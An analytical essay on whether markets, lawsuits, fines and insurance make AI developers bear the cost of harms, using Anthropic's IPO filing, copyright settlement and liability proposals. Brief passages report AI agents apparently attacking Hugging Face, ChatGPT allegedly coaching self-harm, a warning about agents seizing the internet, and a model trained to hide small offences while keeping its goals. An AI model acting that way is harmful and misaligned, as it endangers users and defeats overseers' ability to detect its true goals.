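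Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, The State of AI argued that the company had risked little by discussing existential risk, because doing so set it apart from its rivals. A false statement would harm Anthropic most in a prospectus, because its officers and directors sign it. When the prospectus appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz complained on thezvi that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Anthropic was less outspoken there, perhaps because it was trying to sell shares or because its lawyers had removed anything they could not prove.

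Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told KSAT that such disclosure lets people understand the risks before they invest. Companies also disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, but not because it lists too many. So lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, which makes it hard for readers to tell which ones matter.

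A risk factor informs investors only if reading it changes how they value the shares. Most of Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe probably don't do this, because its leaders had been saying similar things in public for years. The passage on insurance is more useful. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic said that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that Anthropic could face "potentially significant uninsured losses". Shareholders can infer that the company itself would have to pay much of a very large bill.

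Such warnings may protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but they could also help other people who sue the company to show that it knew of the danger. When four nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026, their complaint relied partly on the companies' own statements that the technology could destroy humanity, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

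New reporting laws may give investors more information about AI risks. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their safeguards and the risks of their technology, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will add reporting duties in January 2027. Such reports help most if readers can use them to compare developers. Ordinary shareholders know less than insurers, who can demand answers before they sell a policy. Yet even insurers mostly rely on opinion rather than data when they judge AI risks, according to a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

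### Which company did it

Some AI accidents are easy to trace to a developer. After an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Someone who loses their savings to a phone call with an AI-generated voice will find it harder to identify the developer, because several companies' models could have produced the voice. Harm done with open models is even harder to trace, because anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used.

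Even when the model involved is known, the developer can blame someone else. It might argue that the AI acted on its own, but *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits' complaint cites a California law that rules out this defence. The developer has a better chance if it blames the business that used the model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, the defendant is the company that supplied the software to employers, not the developer of an underlying model.

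A disaster at one developer could also hurt the others. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and an accident at one lowers the value of the industry by $500 billion, spread evenly. The careless developer loses $100 billion and the other four lose $400 billion between them. Share prices would then reflect a good deal of harm, but a developer that had spent heavily on safety would lose as much as the one that had not.

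### A harm that reached the accounts

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate collections, a clear case of harm to outsiders costing a developer money. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit* explains how the case came to threaten the company. A judge had ruled, in essence, that copying the pirated books broke the law, and then let nearly all the American authors affected sue together. Anthropic's lawyers said the books probably numbered in the millions. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, without proof of loss, so the maximum bill ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

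The writers suing Anthropic could show exactly which books it had copied, the law set damages per book, and the company had money. Few harms from unsafe AI are so easy to prove and count. Even here, the settlement was a tiny part of the maximum damages, 0.5% if the maximum was $300 billion. According to Obsolete, judges often cut enormous awards and rarely force a big company out of business, so investors had good reason to expect a smaller bill.

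The settlement would also matter much less today. Anthropic had raised $32 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), and the $1.5 billion settlement equaled nearly 5% of that. At the November 2026 offer price, it equaled only about 0.1% of the company's value.

People injured by an AI system usually have a weaker case than the authors did. As *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains, they generally have to prove that the developer was negligent. That is hard when experts disagree about how much testing is enough.

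Customers face a further obstacle in the contracts they sign. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. If a hospital pays $2 million a year and a faulty model costs it $300 million (invented figures), it can recover at most $2 million. The main exception is copyright, where OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to cover customers' losses. Courts stopped enforcing such liability disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still generally respect them for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Dissatisfied customers can still leave, though, and the contract doesn't limit claims by bystanders.

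### What the lawsuits and fines of 2026 could cost

The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS cites. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They are seeking financial penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

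The nonprofits want a court to stop all five companies from developing or deploying more capable models. Such an order could cost shareholders far more than damages would. If it would cut a developer's value by 30% and investors thought it had a 1% chance of being granted, the share price should fall by 0.3%. That fall would have little to do with how much harm the developer had done, and a careful developer would have no advantage unless the court treated it differently.

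Anthropic priced its shares above the original range six days after the nonprofits sued. Investors apparently did not expect the case to succeed, though nobody knows what they would have paid without the lawsuit.

Regulators can fine a developer before any accident, which helps when an accident would cause more damage than the developer could pay for. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so its maximum fine would have been a little over $1 billion, or 0.1% of its value at the offer price. The maximum rises with a company's sales but doesn't depend on how many people a breach endangers.

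American penalties are smaller. California's S.B. 53 limits them to $1 million a violation, which a developer of Anthropic's size earns in about 15 minutes. An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, put more weight on liability for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reported that the EU has also abandoned a planned directive on AI liability. Lawmakers have made AI risks somewhat easier to see but have done much less to make developers pay for them.

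### Enough money to pay

A company is judgment-proof when the damages for harm it causes exceed its assets. Limited liability then leaves the victims to bear the remaining loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what would bankrupt it.

This weakens the incentive to be careful even if courts work perfectly. Suppose the $50 billion developer could gain $1 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm, and that a court would certainly make it pay everything it had if the harm occurred. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is less than the $1 billion they would gain.

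In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most insurers might cover for one company. Using mid-2025 figures, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups could not. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, and OpenAI might have managed by raising more money. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected the industry's main problem to be developers' inability to pay damages, and was surprised to find it was not. He worried more about the race for customers and overconfident founders.

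Anthropic could now easily meet his $20 billion test. Its cash and short-term investments in September, plus the proceeds before fees from the new shares it sold in November, total about $237 billion. That is nearly 12 times $20 billion, but less than half of a $500 billion bill.

A high share price doesn't mean a developer could pay for the harm it causes, because most of its value consists of future profits, which may disappear after a disaster. Trout notes that ideas and brands are hard to sell when a company fails, and that employees in California are free to join a competitor. Victims would also have to share whatever remained with other creditors. Suppose Anthropic failed with $237 billion in cash, owing $500 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers of computing power (the debts are invented). If all the creditors ranked equally, the victims would get 500/900 of the cash, or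 about $132 billion, which is 26 cents for each dollar they were owed.

Shareholders can also expect to keep some of their money if the government is likely to rescue the company, which Trout calls charity hazard. A government that considered a developer vital to national security might pay the victims itself and keep the company running. Shareholders would then not bear the full cost of the harm, even if the company could afford to pay it.

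### Waiting for the bill

Because investors discount future costs, a $100 billion bill that is certain to come due in 20 years lowers a company's value today by only $17.8 billion if investors require a 9% return. But even someone who plans to sell next year should care about that bill, because next year's buyer will pay less for the shares because of it.

Delay is less of an obstacle to pricing harm from AI than to pricing slow harms such as lung disease from smoking. KSAT reported that Amodei warned in September 2026 that, in as little as six months to a year, an AI system might be able to use a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. If he is even roughly right, that danger falls well within most pension funds' investment horizon. Investors are more likely to overlook harms that build up over decades, such as a gradual loss of human control.

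### Trading on what one knows

The people who know most about a developer's safety often can't trade. Employees are not allowed to trade on important information their company hasn't made public. Most of Anthropic's other early shareholders can't sell for months. Nobody can bet directly against OpenAI's shares, because they are not publicly traded.

An outsider who thinks Anthropic's shares are overpriced can sell them short. Suppose an investor discovers that the larger company in the first example has a 2% yearly chance of doing $500 billion of harm, when everyone else thinks it is 1%. The shares should fall by another $10 billion, or 0.7%. The investor would make about $670,000 on a $100 million bet once everyone else agreed. If that took a year and borrowing the shares cost 1%, or $1 million, the bet would lose money. If the share price moves 2% on an ordinary day, the investor could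 easily lose much more in the meantime.

So even correct information about a developer's safety may not be worth trading on. Investors have a much stronger incentive to look for it when courts make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If the company would always have to pay, the same discovery would be worth $100 billion, or 6.7% of the company's value, and a fund could afford to investigate.

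### Insurance premiums as a price of risk

Insurance can turn a rare disaster into a regular cost. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, an insurer must charge at least $10 million a year, plus its expenses. If better testing halves the chance, the premium can drop by $5 million. That saving raises the developer's profits straight away, and shareholders can see it without understanding the tests. The insurer has a reason to check the tests, because it loses money if it misjudges the risk.

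An insurer may gain more from safety than its customer does. A post for the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the houses nearby. The owner ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street takes it into account. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could pay for safety research that all of them used.

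Insurance can also make insured companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Trout argues that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. That is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, since fear of losing business already makes companies careful about ordinary product failures.

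In late 2026 insurers are mostly withdrawing AI cover instead of setting conditions for it. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Specialist AI policies generally pay no more than $25–50 million. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, which is 0.06% of the harm in the first example.

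The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. One problem is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI. Another is that a fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurance spreads separate losses across many customers, which doesn't work if they all have losses at the same time.

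Developers can set up their own insurance company, known as a captive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so. A captive sets money aside, but unless it passes some of the risk to outside insurers, the developer is paying the premium to itself. The premium then provides no independent estimate of how dangerous the developer is.

Compulsory insurance would not help much if developers rarely had to pay for harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that an insurer pays what its customer owes, so premiums are low when the customer is unlikely to owe anything.

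*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining compulsory insurance with liability rules based on those for nuclear power. After a catastrophic accident, or one that could easily have been catastrophic, victims would claim only from the developer and would not have to prove negligence. This would settle most arguments over who should pay. But the law would also cap the developer's liability, so its share price would still not reflect harm above the cap. CSIS adds that America has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, which makes them far easier to supervise than AI systems.

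Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, could produce a public price for AI risk. Investors put up the money in advance and earn extra interest, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. If an AI bond paid 4 percentage points more than a safe bond, and investors wanted one of those points as compensation for bearing the risk, they would expect to lose about 3% a year. Traders who learned of a new danger could sell the bond, and everyone would see its price fall. The money would also be available to victims even if the developer went bankrupt. Defining the disaster would be harder than it is for hurricanes, where wind speed can be measured, because people might argue for years over whether an AI system had caused a power cut. And if an AI disaster would also crash the stock market, investors would demand more compensation, which would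 make the danger look greater than it was.

### Making near misses expensive

The worst AI catastrophes would cause more damage than any company, insurer or bond could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, its developer would pay for that risk as well as for the actual damage. The aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

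In a simplified version, let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe too large to pay for, H its cost, and n the yearly chance of a related near miss. The punitive damages for each near miss should be

pH / n

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $5 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $0.5 billion a year. It also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that does $100 million of damage (all figures are invented). If a near miss happens, the court should add $5 billion ($0.5 billion divided by 0.1) to the $100 million. The developer then expects to pay $0.5 billion a year for the catastrophic risk, while it can still pay.

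If investors believed the courts would do this, the proposal would fix several of the failures. A large developer could afford to pay $5 billion, and it might have to pay within a few years. Someone who had spotted the danger could profit from a near miss while the market was still open. A court might count events like the hacking incidents of summer 2026 as near misses.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to the proposal. It would be a new use of punitive damages, and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In the example, the punitive damages are 50 times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten times or more will rarely be acceptable. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If they put that chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the bill would rise from $5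 billion to $50 billion. Developers might find such awards too unpredictable to guide their decisions.

Near misses may also be hard to identify, and a developer could try to prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train a model to avoid small, visible offences while leaving the model's underlying goals unchanged. If this cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, the expected punitive damages would drop from $0.5 billion a year to $0.05 billion, but a catastrophe would be just as likely. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a danger. He would make the damages depend on how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk, but the jury would then have another difficult number to estimate.

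Some catastrophes may give no warning, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works badly for these. He also concedes that it can't make a leading developer pay for provoking its rivals into a race.

Weil would also make developers pay for some harms without proof of negligence, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already must. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims already have health or other insurance. Developers would buy insurance for the same injuries and raise prices to cover the cost, so the public might pay more than the extra safety was worth. This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, which most existing policies would not cover.

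In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI, while Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil has a good case for harms that developers can pay for, because liability rises with the damage in a way that a capped fine does not. Rules about what developers may build are a better tool for catastrophes that come without warning, because they don't rely on anyone collecting money afterwards.

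### Four kinds of harm

The table compares four kinds of harm as of December 2026. The entries on trading apply to listed developers, so they don't cover OpenAI.

| Condition | Product failure | Mass lawsuit | Industry-wide backlash | Uninsurable catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors can see the risk | Mostly, since customers complain | Once someone sues | Partly | Barely, and without reliable odds |
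| Someone can trace the harm | Usually | Often, but the developer may blame its customer | Yes, but innocent developers suffer too | Perhaps not |
| Law or customers make the company pay | Customers leave, though contracts limit damages | Sometimes, and often for less than the harm | Through lost sales and new rules | Hardly at all |
| The company can pay | Yes | Usually, if it is large | Mostly, if it is large | No |
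| The cost comes soon enough | Yes | Usually, though cases take years | Yes | Possibly |
| Someone can trade on the information | Yes | Yes | Yes, by betting against several developers | Only if others take fright beforehand |
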